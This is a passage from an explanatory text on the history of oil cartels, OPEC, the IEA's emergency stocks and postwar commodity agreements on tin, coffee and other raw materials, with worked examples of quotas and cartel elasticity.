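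The figure is a limited measure of how well the regime works. It covers tariffs but not subsidies or export controls. Many most-favoured-nation duties are zero or very low, so governments may be following the rule where it is easy to follow. The figure also cannot show whether they would still follow it in a recession.

In October 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the quota for steel imports and doubling the duty on imports above it to 50 percent. It also planned to negotiate compensation with the countries that supply the steel, as GATT requires when a government wants to exceed a bound tariff.

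## Oil producers and oil consumers, 1928 to 2026

Governments set tariffs, so only governments could bargain over them at Geneva in 1947. In the oil trade, a few companies decided how much to produce and what to charge, and had been making agreements with one another since the 1920s. The producing countries' governments took over those decisions in the 1970s, and those of the importing countries then formed their own regime.

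### The company agreements of 1928

The Turkish Petroleum Company struck oil near Kirkuk, Iraq, in October 1927. Its owners were the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP), Royal Dutch Shell, a French company, a group of American firms and the businessman Calouste Gulbenkian. In July 1928 they signed the Red Line Agreement, promising not to seek oil separately inside a line that enclosed most of the former Ottoman Empire. The agreement prevented any of them from developing Arabian oil alone and undercutting the rest.

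The promise did not bind Standard Oil of California, which had not signed the agreement. The company obtained a concession in Saudi Arabia in 1933 and found oil there in 1938. Two of the American partners in Iraq wanted a share of the concession, and the agreement ended in 1948 so that they could buy one.

In September 1928 the heads of Shell, Anglo-Persian and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now part of ExxonMobil) met at Achnacarry, a castle in the Scottish Highlands. They agreed that each company would keep its existing share of sales in every market, and the same share of any growth. They left out the United States, where antitrust law forbade such deals.

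The companies also priced oil as if all of it came from the American coast of the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose a barrel costs $1.00 there, and freight to Italy costs 40 cents from Texas and 25 cents from the Persian Gulf. An Italian refiner pays $1.40 for either barrel, and the seller of the Persian Gulf barrel keeps the 15 cents saved on freight. A single price in each port protected expensive American oil from cheap Middle Eastern oil. It also made cheating easier to spot, because any lower quotation was a breach.

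American independents and Soviet and Romanian exporters kept selling below the agreed prices. The three companies revised their deal several times and had given it up by the time war began in 1939.

### How Texas limited output

In October 1930 prospectors found the East Texas field, the largest then known in the United States. Under American law oil belonged to whoever pumped it, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so every owner had a reason to pump as fast as possible. The price fell from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents in the summer of 1931. The governor of Texas sent the National Guard to close the wells.

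The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency founded to regulate railways, then took charge of limiting output. Each month it estimated how much Texas oil buyers would want at about the current price. It subtracted the output of small wells, which it exempted, and divided the rest among the larger wells in proportion to each one's permitted maximum.

In an example with invented numbers, buyers want 1 million barrels a day and exempt wells produce 400,000. The larger wells could produce 2 million but may supply only the remaining 600,000, or 30 percent of their maximum, so they may run nine days in a 30-day month. In the early 1960s the actual limit was often about eight days.

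Producers smuggled "hot oil" out of the state until Congress banned its shipment across state lines in 1935. Import duties, and from 1959 import quotas, kept foreign oil from replacing the oil that Texas held back. The commission could send inspectors to any well and take producers who broke its rules to court. The founders of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, later copied the commission's quotas, but they had no court or police force to enforce them.

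### The oil agreement of 1944

During the Second World War, American officials worried that their country was using up its own oil, and they wanted Middle Eastern oil to be developed in an orderly way. In August 1944 the United States and Britain signed an agreement to create an International Petroleum Commission with four members from each country. The commission would estimate world demand and recommend how much each producing region should supply. The two governments would then try to persuade their companies to comply.

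Independent producers in Texas feared that the commission would bring in cheap imports and give federal officials control over their wells. The large companies wanted protection from antitrust suits, and the agreement did not clearly provide it. President Roosevelt withdrew the agreement from the Senate in January 1945. Negotiators signed a weaker version that September, but the Senate never voted on it. The charter of the International Trade Organization failed in Congress in much the same way a few years later.

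The companies coordinated without a treaty. By the 1950s the seven largest Western firms, the "Seven Sisters", jointly owned most of the big Middle Eastern concessions in overlapping combinations. This let each firm see its partners' production plans and made it hard for any of them to expand at the others' expense.

### Posted prices and the founding of OPEC

The governments that owned the oil collected taxes and royalties based on a "posted price", which the companies announced. From about 1950 a typical contract gave the government half the difference between the posted price and the cost of production. The companies could sell oil for less than the posted price, but they still owed tax based on the posted price.

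In the late 1950s new producers and Soviet exports pushed market prices down. The companies responded by cutting the posted price, first in February 1959 and again in August 1960, without the governments' consent. The next table shows how the cuts affected a barrel of Saudi light crude, assuming a production cost of 20 cents.

| | Posted price | Government's half of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1959 | $2.08 | $0.94 |
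| After the first cut | $1.90 | $0.85 |
| After the second cut | $1.76 | $0.78 |

Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela met in Baghdad in September 1960 and founded OPEC. Venezuela pressed hardest for worldwide output limits on the Texas model, according to the *Handbook of OPEC and the Global Energy Order*. The others mainly wanted to stop the cuts in posted prices. They had little choice, because the oil companies still decided how much each country produced. In the 1960s OPEC's members prevented further cuts but did not raise posted prices.

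### How power shifted by 1973

The idle wells of Texas were also an emergency reserve for the United States and its allies. Colgan recalls in *40 years after the oil crisis* that Arab producers had tried embargoes in 1956 and 1967, and that both times American producers could pump more to help replace the lost oil. American output peaked in 1970. By 1972 the Railroad Commission was letting producers run at full capacity, so the country had almost nothing left to add in a crisis.

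Producing governments meanwhile began to take over the companies' operations. Iraq nationalised its main concession in 1972, and Saudi Arabia bought out its American partners in stages between 1973 and 1980. Most of the large Gulf takeovers were still unfinished in October 1973, but the governments could already dictate terms because companies that refused had nowhere else to get the oil.

On 16 October 1973, ten days into a war between Israel and Egypt and Syria, the Gulf members of OPEC raised the posted price by 70 percent without negotiating. Arab producers then cut output and stopped sales to the United States because it supported Israel. By December the posted price was $11.65, up from $2.90 in the middle of the year.

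The political scientist Jeff Colgan argues that the embargo probably mattered least. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan, 2014), he puts the loss at about 4 percent of OPEC's output for a few months. Companies rerouted oil from other producers to the embargoed countries, and Saudi Arabia secretly supplied the American military. The higher posted price did more, because it raised the tax companies paid on every barrel, and they passed the cost on. The queues at American filling stations came largely from domestic price controls.

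Even so, a loss of 4 percent can raise prices sharply when drivers and factories cannot quickly use less oil. Buyers also did not know in October how far the cuts would go. Importing governments learned from the embargo that a supplier could single one of them out, and they designed their response mainly to address that danger.

### The consumers' answer

Sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in November 1974 and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run it. France stayed out until 1992, partly to avoid antagonising Arab producers. Members had to hold oil stocks equal to 60 days of net imports, and the requirement later rose to 90 days. A country with net imports of 2 million barrels a day must therefore keep 180 million barrels, in government tanks or at companies it requires to store oil.

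The agreement also contained a formula for sharing oil. If the group lost at least 7 percent of its normal supply, each member had to cut consumption by 7 percent. At a loss of 12 percent, the required cut rose to 10 percent. Members would cover the remaining gap from stocks, in proportion to the stocks they had to hold.

Suppose the group has two members. Country A produces two-thirds of the oil it uses, and country B imports all of its oil. An embargo cuts B's imports by a quarter, which is 10 percent of the group's supply.

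| Million barrels a day | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Normal imports | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Consumption after the 7 percent cut | 5.58 | 3.72 |
| Oil taken from stocks | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Supply each may keep | 5.48 | 3.52 |
| Supply after the embargo | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Transfer | Gives 0.52 | Receives 0.52 |

Without sharing, B would lose a quarter of its oil and A would lose none, whereas with sharing, both would consume 7 percent less. An exporter would then gain little by targeting one member, provided that A actually gave up its oil.

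The drafters made it hard for members to block the sharing measures. Once the agency's staff found that the shortage had reached the threshold, the measures would take effect unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. Two decades later, the World Trade Organization adopted a similar rule for its panels' decisions.

The agency has never activated the full sharing system. The Iranian revolution of 1979 reduced world supply by less than the threshold, but importers competed to build up stocks and prices more than doubled. The sharing system, designed for larger shortages, could not stop this competition. Members later turned to a simpler method, in which they agree case by case to sell part of their stocks at the same time.

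Colgan counts three embargoes by producers between 1956 and 1973 and none in the four decades that followed. The oil stocks may have discouraged further embargoes, but exporters had also learned that they could not control where oil went after they sold it.

### Quotas and the swing producer

High prices after 1979 led consumers to use less oil and companies to develop fields in Alaska, Mexico and the North Sea. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by almost half in six years. In 1982 OPEC's members, who decide by consensus, set formal production quotas for the first time.

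A quota usually starts from a baseline, the output or capacity the group assigns to a member before any cut. If everyone cuts by 10 percent, a member with a baseline of 4 million barrels a day may produce 3.6 million, and one with 5 million may produce 4.5 million. Members therefore gain more from arguing about baselines than about the size of the cut. In the 1980s, when members discussed basing quotas on oil reserves, several governments sharply raised their official reserve estimates without announcing comparable discoveries. Many analysts suspect they were trying to get larger quotas.

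Spare capacity is output that a country can start within 30 days and sustain for at least 90. It lets a producer replace lost supplies or threaten to flood the market, but the wells are expensive and earn nothing while idle. Saudi Arabia held most of it, and in the early 1980s it acted as swing producer, adjusting its output to meet the demand left after other producers had sold their oil.

The next example uses invented numbers close to those of the time. The other members' quotas add up to 13 million barrels a day.

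| Million barrels a day | Others keep quotas | Others exceed quotas by 10 percent | They do so and demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for OPEC oil | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Output of other members | 13.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Left for Saudi Arabia | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Modest cheating by other producers reduces the swing producer's sales by a quarter, and a fall in demand reduces the remainder by more than half. Output in Saudi Arabia, the swing producer, dropped from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in August 1985.

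Saudi Arabia then gave up the role. It offered refiners contracts that based the price of crude on what their petrol and heating oil later sold for. This made a profit on every barrel nearly certain, so refiners bought as much as they could. Oil fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to around $10 by the middle of 1986. In December OPEC's members agreed on new quotas.

The price collapse hurt honest members as well as cheats, just as the end of the deal hurt both countries in the example of the two exporters. It also hurt producers outside OPEC, which had benefited from Saudi restraint without contributing to it. The threat of a repeat could deter overproduction only if other members believed that Saudi Arabia would accept the same losses again.

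### Does OPEC restrain its members?

Colgan tests whether OPEC members produce less oil than they would without the organization. The study concentrates on the period after 1982. It looks mainly at output because low prices may lead ministers to cut quotas, while lower quotas may raise prices, so simply comparing prices with quotas cannot separate cause from effect.

| Comparison | What a cartel should produce | What Colgan found |
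|---|---|---|
| Output in the five years before and after joining | Slower growth after joining | Almost the same growth |
| Output and quotas, 1982 to 2009 | Output at or below quota | Nine main members together over quota in 96 percent of months |
| Monthly changes in quotas and output | Output follows quotas | Quota changes explain 1.8 percent of the variation |
| Members and similar non-members | Members use up reserves more slowly | No significant difference |

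Colgan found that the nine OPEC members exceeded their quotas by 10 percent on average, or about 1.8 million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia exceeded its quota in 82 percent of months. Colgan used the American government's estimates of output, because members that cheat have a reason to misreport theirs. The economist James Smith, using data from a different period, put average overproduction at 4 percent.

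A member that pumps 10 percent above its quota might still produce less than it would have with no quota, so cheating alone does not show that quotas have no effect. The last comparison therefore uses depletion rates, meaning a year's output divided by proven reserves. A country with proven reserves of 100 billion barrels that produces 2 billion a year has a depletion rate of 2 percent.

Colgan compared 42 oil-producing countries over about thirty years with an equation of this form:

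depletion rate = a + b·(OPEC member) + other factors.

With no other factors in the equation, b was −3.96, so OPEC members depleted their reserves about four percentage points more slowly than other countries. When Colgan controlled for reserves per person, investment risk, war, sanctions, the type of government and world economic growth, the estimate shrank to −0.73 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Countries with large reserves and small populations have less need to pump quickly and also tend to join OPEC.

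The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.96 and a 95 percent range of roughly −2.6 to +1.2. That range includes both zero and an effect two-thirds as large as the original gap, so the data are not enough to determine whether OPEC restrains its members.

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar objection in *Does OPEC Matter?*, an exchange with Colgan. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than Colgan's model predicted, or 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009. Colgan says this was less than 2 percent of the world market and would raise long-run prices by a few percent at most. Levi replies that an average over several decades may hide shorter periods of much greater restraint.

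Colgan and Levi also disagree about investment. Colgan treats a poor business climate as an independent reason for low output. Levi suggests that a government intent on holding back oil may make little effort to attract investors. Colgan answers that Nigeria, Venezuela, Iraq and others have repeatedly said they want to produce more. Levi accepts this for those countries but still thinks the core members around the Gulf may be holding back investment.

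Saudi Arabia is a separate case. Its depletion rate was about 1.6 points lower than predicted, a difference just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia may move prices on its own, since it cut output from 1982 to 1985, raised it in 1985 and 1986, and replaced lost supplies after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The events of 1986 are hard to explain if Saudi decisions had no effect on the price, but they are stronger evidence of one large producer's power than of the power of the organisation's quotas.

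Other researchers think OPEC has more influence. Morriss reviewed the literature in *Competition in Global Oil Markets*, published by an American group that campaigns against dependence on oil, and concluded that the international oil market is not free. Smith takes a position in between, describing OPEC as less than a smoothly working cartel but much more than a set of rivals acting separately.

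If quotas do so little, members need another reason to stay in OPEC. Colgan suggests that they gain prestige from being thought powerful, and found that membership was associated with diplomatic missions from about nine more countries. When Ecuador joined in 1973, eleven countries began sending representatives within the period measured and one stopped. When it suspended its membership in 1992, no country began sending representatives and Poland withdrew its mission. Ecuador rejoined in 2007 and gained representatives from another eighteen countries over five years. Some of these changes may have had other causes, since countries often join when oil is making them richer.

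### The pact with Russia

American companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2014 their output was growing by about a million barrels a day each year. Saudi Arabia refused to cut its own output to make room for theirs. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016.

In late 2016 OPEC's members agreed to cut output by 1.2 million barrels a day, and Russia and ten other producers agreed to cut almost 600,000 more. The enlarged group became known as OPEC+. It included the world's two largest oil exporters, but Russia's private companies and harsh winters made it harder for Moscow to raise or lower output.

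The arrangement broke down in March 2020. The coronavirus pandemic was sharply reducing demand, and OPEC proposed further cuts of 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused, arguing in effect that the cuts would help American shale. Saudi Arabia slashed its prices and announced that it would pump more than 12 million barrels a day. The oil price fell by about a quarter in one day.

OPEC+ agreed on 12 April 2020 to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of world output before the pandemic. Storage tanks were filling up, and President Trump was pressing for a deal to save American producers. Members carried out most of the cut. Those that exceeded their limits promised to compensate with deeper cuts later, a penalty OPEC's older quotas had lacked.

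This is better evidence of joint restraint than anything in the years Colgan studied. Some of the wells would have closed anyway, since companies had nowhere to store the oil. But OPEC+ kept large cuts in place after demand began to recover, when its members could have sold more.

The group cut production again in 2022 and 2023. Eight members finished restoring 2.2 million barrels a day in September 2025, a year ahead of schedule, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ 8 to fully unwind 2.2mn b/d voluntary cuts in Sep* (2025). The plan included an extra 300,000 barrels a day for the United Arab Emirates, which had been complaining about its production baseline.

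### The closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and struck energy facilities around it. Exporters could not ship their oil, and once their storage was full they had to close wells. OPEC's output fell from 30.0 million barrels a day in February to 20.0 million in March, according to figures Halabi, Itayim and Calik published for the price-reporting firm Argus. Iraq's production fell by 60 percent in a month.

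On 11 March the members of the IEA agreed to release 400 million barrels from their stocks, the sixth joint release since 1974 and by far the largest. The earlier releases were in 1991, 2005 and 2011, and twice in 2022. By 15 March governments had promised slightly more than the target (IEA 2026).

| Region | Million barrels promised | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 195.8 | Government stocks |
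| Asia and Oceania | 108.6 | Government stocks |
| Europe | 107.5 | Stocks that companies must hold |
| Total | 411.9 | |

Asian members, which depend most on Gulf oil, began releasing stocks at once, and the others were to follow at the end of the month. The Americas provided almost half of the oil, although the United States, as a net exporter of petroleum, has no duty under the 90-day rule to hold any stocks. Countries outside the agency also benefited, because the extra oil held down the world price.

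The 400 million barrels would cover the March drop in OPEC's output for 40 days. The agency called the release a "welcome buffer" and said reopening the strait mattered more. Stocks can make up for lost supply during a storm or a short war, but the fighting was still going on in November. Since the fighting began, Brent crude, the international benchmark, has traded between $72 and $114 a barrel, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

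### Why the Emirates left

In late April the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May, after more than fifty years as a member. Its state oil company had raised capacity by nearly 40 percent in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National put the country's OPEC+ quota at 3.4 million, which left 30 percent of that capacity idle.

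By a rough calculation, the Emirates could earn more by leaving. At $70 a barrel, 3.4 million barrels a day bring in $238 million. If the Emirates produced at full capacity and the extra oil pushed the price down by a tenth, to $63, it would earn about $306 million a day. The other exporters would bear most of the cost of the lower price.

That incentive had existed for years, so it does not explain the timing of the exit. The blockade made leaving easier, because the Emirates could not export much more oil anyway and the announcement hardly moved the market. Relations with Saudi Arabia had also worsened over Yemen, Sudan and Israel. Halabi and colleagues think that the Emirates wanted freedom from negotiated limits more than a higher quota. The Emirates left before an outside review of members' capacity could take effect, even though it might have raised their baseline.

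The long-term outlook for oil may also have influenced the UAE's decision to leave OPEC. Jorge Leon of the consultancy Rystad Energy told Axios, in *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*, that with demand nearing a peak, waiting inside a quota system starts to look like "leaving money on the table". A producer that expects its oil to be worth less in twenty years has less reason to leave it in the ground for the sake of an agreement. In the model of the two exporters, this is a lower value of d, the weight each side gives the future.

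When the Emirates left, OPEC lost spare capacity as well as output. The Emirates was one of the few members besides Saudi Arabia with much spare capacity, so Saudi Arabia now has to do more to steady prices, as it did before 1986.

### The targets for December 2026

The seven remaining countries that manage the group's voluntary cuts raised their targets six times in 2026. The last increase, of about 188,000 barrels a day for September, finished reversing a 2023 cut, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ approves September output hike, completes 2023 cuts rollback* (2026). In November they decided to keep the September levels for December (Lee, *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*, 2026). Interfax's *Seven OPEC+ countries to maintain September oil production quotas in October* (2026) lists those levels, which appear below beside the Argus estimates of output before and after the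 blockade began.

| Million barrels a day | Target, December 2026 | Output, February 2026 | Output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.478 | 10.88 | 7.00 |
| Russia | 9.949 | 9.00 | 9.32 |
| Iraq | 4.431 | 4.23 | 1.70 |
| Kuwait | 2.676 | 2.59 | 1.17 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.628 | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| Algeria | 1.007 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Oman | 0.841 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | 31.010 | 29.92 | 22.89 |

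Higher targets had little effect on Gulf producers that could not meet the old ones. Kazakhstan, whose exports do not pass through the Strait of Hormuz, exceeded its March target by 350,000 barrels a day.

OPEC+ had planned to base its 2027 quotas on the first independent assessment of each member's capacity. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* reports that the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton spent two years on it. An outside estimate could have reduced members' old temptation to inflate their baselines, but governments could still reject it. The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called this too low and warned that it might leave if its quota did not rise, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Kazakhstan also disputed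 its figure.

Ministers met online on 29 November and put off the decision until June 2027 at the latest. They kept the existing targets for the first quarter without publishing a list. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that Iraq's oil ministry denied any plan to withdraw. But the country was reportedly seeking a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, a million more than the consultants thought it could produce.

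Rystad expects the 17 countries with quotas to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, some 2 million below their combined target, but expects demand for their oil to be 28.5 million. In Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), Leon estimated a smaller surplus of 1.5 million barrels a day. On either estimate, the group would produce too much oil to hold up the price even if every member kept within its quota.

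## Agreements on tin, coffee and other raw materials, 1931 to 1989

According to the World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*, OPEC is the only arrangement that still manages a commodity market, although governments created nearly 30 agreements on metals, crops and other non-energy commodities during the twentieth century. Most of the others collapsed, but a few ended because they had finished their work. Tin producers, for example, formed a pool in 1921 to sell surplus stocks from the war and dissolved it three years later.

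Brazil found early that withholding supplies to raise prices encouraged growers in other countries, which was the main difficulty with controlling supply. It grew over 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began withholding supplies in 1905. By 1940 it had destroyed large stocks at great expense and its share had fallen to 55 percent, according to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025).

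### Tin, 1931 to 1985

The Depression cut demand for tin, and in 1931 the governments of Bolivia, Malaya, Nigeria and the Dutch East Indies agreed to limit their exports. By 1932 they had reduced quotas to about a third of 1929 output, and the price roughly doubled between 1931 and 1934. The World Bank counts the schemes of the 1930s as failures because they did not stabilise the price, but they raised it for a time. Hillman (1988) notes that critics have criticised the effects especially harshly in Malaya, the largest producer.

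A new agreement took effect in 1956, this time with consuming countries as members. Its council set a floor and ceiling for the tin price and gave a manager a reserve of money and metal, called a buffer stock, to keep the price between them. The manager bought tin when the price neared the floor and sold it when the price neared the ceiling. If buying was not enough, the council could declare a "control period" and limit each producing country's exports.

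A buffer stock can deal with a temporary surplus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mines supply 10,000 tonnes a year more than buyers want at a floor price of £8,000 a tonne. The stock's manager spends £80 million a year to buy the surplus. If demand recovers after two years, the manager can sell the 20,000 tonnes and recover the money. If the surplus lasts ten years, the manager needs £800 million plus interest, and cannot sell the metal without pushing the price below the floor.

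The tin stock failed to hold either the ceiling or the floor price. In 1977 its manager ran out of metal during a boom, and the price rose above the ceiling. Members then raised the price range. The high price attracted new mines in Brazil, which was not a member, while can makers turned to aluminium. The United States, a member since 1976, declined to join the sixth agreement in 1982, as did Bolivia. The remaining producers cut their exports by almost 40 percent, but Brazil more than tripled its output between 1981 and 1985.

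The sixth agreement also inherited 27,666 tonnes of unsold tin from the fifth, according to SUNS (1987), a news bulletin on trade and development. Its manager borrowed to keep buying tin. On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it could not pay its debts. McFadden recounts in *The Collapse of Tin* that the council had borrowed over £900 million and that member governments did not approve more money. The price of tin fell from £8,900 to £5,500 a tonne, and mines closed.

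Banks and metal brokers sued the member governments of the International Tin Council. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the creditors could not collect the council's debts from its members. The two sides settled the next year for £182.5 million.

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. Delegates from developing countries instead blamed a lack of money, arguing that the common fund for commodity agreements, which the United Nations was still trying to set up, would have prevented the default. A larger fund would have delayed the default, but it would also have had to buy more unwanted tin if the floor price had stayed the same. According to Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, producers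 later tried to restrict supply without the consumers' participation, but sales from Brazil and China largely defeated the attempt.

In a later book, summarised by the International Tin Association, Hillman disputes the usual verdict, arguing that one spectacular failure does not discredit all commodity control and that the free market has since produced both extremely low and extremely high tin prices.

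### Coffee and the Cold War

Overproduction brought coffee prices down in the late 1950s, shortly before Fidel Castro's revolution in Cuba. American officials feared that poverty in other coffee-growing countries would help communists there too. The United States therefore backed the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 to stabilize Central America, and European governments backed it to help their former colonies. American coffee drinkers in effect paid for foreign aid through the price of coffee.

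The International Coffee Agreement initially had 32 exporting members, which accounted for about 95 percent of world exports, and 22 importing members, which accounted for about 90 percent of imports, according to the International Coffee Organization, which ran the agreement. Each exporting member received a quota, and the quotas together were meant to match estimated demand. Bilder, in *The International Coffee Agreement*, calls this quota system the agreement's most important feature.

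Importing countries did much of the work of enforcing the coffee quotas. A Senate Finance Committee report describes the bill that let the American president require a certificate of origin with every shipment and limit imports from non-members. An exporter that had used up its quota could not get a valid certificate for another shipment, so customs officers in New York could turn the coffee away. OPEC has never had such help, because oil importers do not want to enforce its quotas.

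The quotas did not cover sales to countries outside the agreement. Exporters sold surplus coffee there at a discount, and some of it re-entered member countries on false papers. According to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*, importing members were complaining by 1989 that non-members were getting the high-quality coffee that members wanted, at much lower prices.

The coffee quotas operated for only about two-thirds of the period from 1963 to 1989. They had lapsed by 1973, and a severe frost in Brazil in 1975 caused the sharpest price rise of the modern era, according to Daily Coffee News' *A Brief History of Coffee Price Volatility in the Modern Era* (2014). Members brought the quotas back in 1980, with a rule for suspending them if prices moved too far, and suspended them in 1986 after another jump. They restored the quotas in 1987 and abandoned them in July 1989. Foli (2015)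 reports in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* that by 1992 the price was at its lowest in twenty years.

A dispute over export shares explains the 1989 collapse of the coffee quotas better than Viet Nam's rise as an exporter, the cause given by the World Bank. Viet Nam sold only a percent or two of the world's coffee that year and did most of its expanding afterwards. The United States wanted larger quotas for the mild Central American coffees that its roasters preferred and an end to cheap sales outside the agreement, but Brazil refused to give up part of its own quota. The United States also had less reason to compromise as its fear of communism in Latin America faded, although the quotas ended four months before the Berlin Wall fell.

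Even so, Coggins considers coffee the best example among five commodity agreements and says the other four, for cocoa, sugar, rubber and tin, had modest success at most.

### Copper, bauxite and uranium

The oil price rise of 1973 encouraged exporters of other raw materials to try to raise their own prices. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire had formed a council of copper exporters in 1967 and mined roughly a third of the copper produced outside the communist countries. When the price fell by more than half in 1974, they agreed to cut exports by 10 percent, and later by 15 percent. The cuts hardly affected the price. Other mines and scrap dealers could supply copper, and Chile badly needed foreign currency. The members gave up the cuts in 1976.

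Producers of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, did better at first. They founded an association in 1974, and Jamaica imposed a levy tied to the price of aluminium, which raised its bauxite revenue about sevenfold. Aluminium companies could not quickly replace Jamaican ore because they had built refineries to process it. But Australia, the largest producer in the association, did not copy the levy, and companies expanded there and in Guinea instead. Jamaica's output fell by about a third in two years.

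The uranium cartel began in 1972, before the oil embargo. The United States had closed its market to foreign uranium, so producers from Canada, France, South Africa and Australia, together with the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, divided the remaining customers and set minimum prices, with support from several of their governments. Uranium rose from about $6 a pound in 1972 to about $40 in 1976, but the cartel's part in this is disputed. The oil shock had also increased interest in nuclear power, and the American reactor builder Westinghouse had promised its customers tens of millions of pounds of uranium that it did not own. Leaked documents exposed the cartel in 1976, after it had stopped meeting.

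### The arithmetic of cartel power

A cartel's power over the price depends on how buyers and outside producers respond to price changes. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Let s be the cartel's share of the market, eD the elasticity of world demand (ignoring its minus sign) and eS the elasticity of outside supply.

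Suppose the world uses 100 units and the price rises by 1 percent. Buyers use eD fewer units. Outsiders, who produce 100(1 − s) units, add (1 − s) × eS. The cartel loses both amounts from sales of 100s units, so its sales fall by this percentage:

e = (eD + (1 − s) × eS) / s.

A cut in output increases revenue if e is below 1, because the price rises by a larger percentage than sales fall, and reduces revenue if e is above 1. The cases below use assumed values. The last column is approximate because it treats the elasticity as constant over a 10 percent price rise.

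| Illustration | s | eD | eS | e | Revenue after a 10 percent price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cartel, slow responses | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.73 | Up 2 percent |
| Larger cartel, stronger responses | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.80 | Down 10 percent |
| Smaller cartel, stronger responses | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.81 | Down 21 percent |

In the first case, e is (0.2 + 0.64 × 0.1) / 0.36, or about 0.73. In the second, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5, or 1.8. The larger cartel does worse because its customers and competitors respond more strongly.

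Those responses grow with time. In the first months after a price rise, a factory has to run the machines it already owns, and a rival mine can add little to its output. Within several years, the factory can switch materials and the rival can open a new mine, as happened with aluminium cans and Brazilian tin. The outsiders' growth also reduces s, which raises e further. A price rise can therefore increase a cartel's earnings for a few years before it ruins the cartel.

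The test considers only revenue, but a member that produces less also has lower costs, so some cuts can raise profits even when e is slightly above 1. Governments that need foreign currency to pay for imports may still find the loss of revenue hard to accept.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. It combined broad samples of cartels with detailed histories of 19 industries, which had 50 cartels in total. It left out state-run cartels such as OPEC, because governments also pursue stability and political influence.

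The average duration of cartels in the broad samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 3.7-year average comes from a study of international cartels between the world wars and covers only the 28 that ended before the Second World War, while the average for all 71 cartels in the study was 8.3 years. In the 19 industries, the average was 14 years but the median was 6, because a few cartels lasted for decades. Many others collapsed within a year, so the average doesn't describe a typical cartel very well.

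The histories of the 19 industries give these causes of breakdown. The shares do not add up to 100 percent because some histories give no cause and some cartels had not ended.

| Cause | Share of the 50 cartels |
|---|---|
| Entry by outside producers | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15 percent |
| Legal action | A little over 10 percent |
| Cheating | Less than 10 percent |

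Cheating, the danger in the example of the two oil exporters, ended only three of the 50. In four of the broad samples, with 23 to 71 cartels each, "cheating and disagreement" was classed as the cause of 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns, but that category also includes open quarrels over market shares. Cheating may also look less important than it is because successful cartels spend heavily on preventing it. Members of a citric acid cartel in the 1990s reported their sales every month, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy from one that had sold too little.

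Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, and that those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may be partly a symptom of instability, since a stable cartel has little need to punish anyone.

Many of the cartels in these samples are there because they were prosecuted, and others because they left historians good records. The most secretive cartels may have lasted longer or shorter than these. The tin agreement's 29 years still look long by comparison, and it had governments to pay for its stocks.

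### Why the agreements ended and oil lasted

The World Bank traces six agreements from the decades after 1945 that included both exporters and importers.

| Commodity | Years | Main method | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1949 to 1971 | Guaranteed maximum and minimum prices | Could not stabilise prices as a boom began |
| Sugar | 1953 to 1984 | Export quotas and stocks | The European Community exported from outside |
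| Tin | 1954 to 1985 | Buffer stock and export quotas | The council ran out of money |
| Coffee | 1962 to 1989 | Export quotas | Members could not agree on new quotas |
| Cocoa | 1972 to 1993 | Buffer stock | The largest producer and largest consumer stayed out |
| Rubber | 1979 to 1999 | Buffer stock | Producers withdrew after the Asian financial crisis |

Only some of these agreements made prices steadier. The World Bank found that prices varied less under the tin and wheat agreements than at other times, more under the sugar agreements, and about as much under the others.

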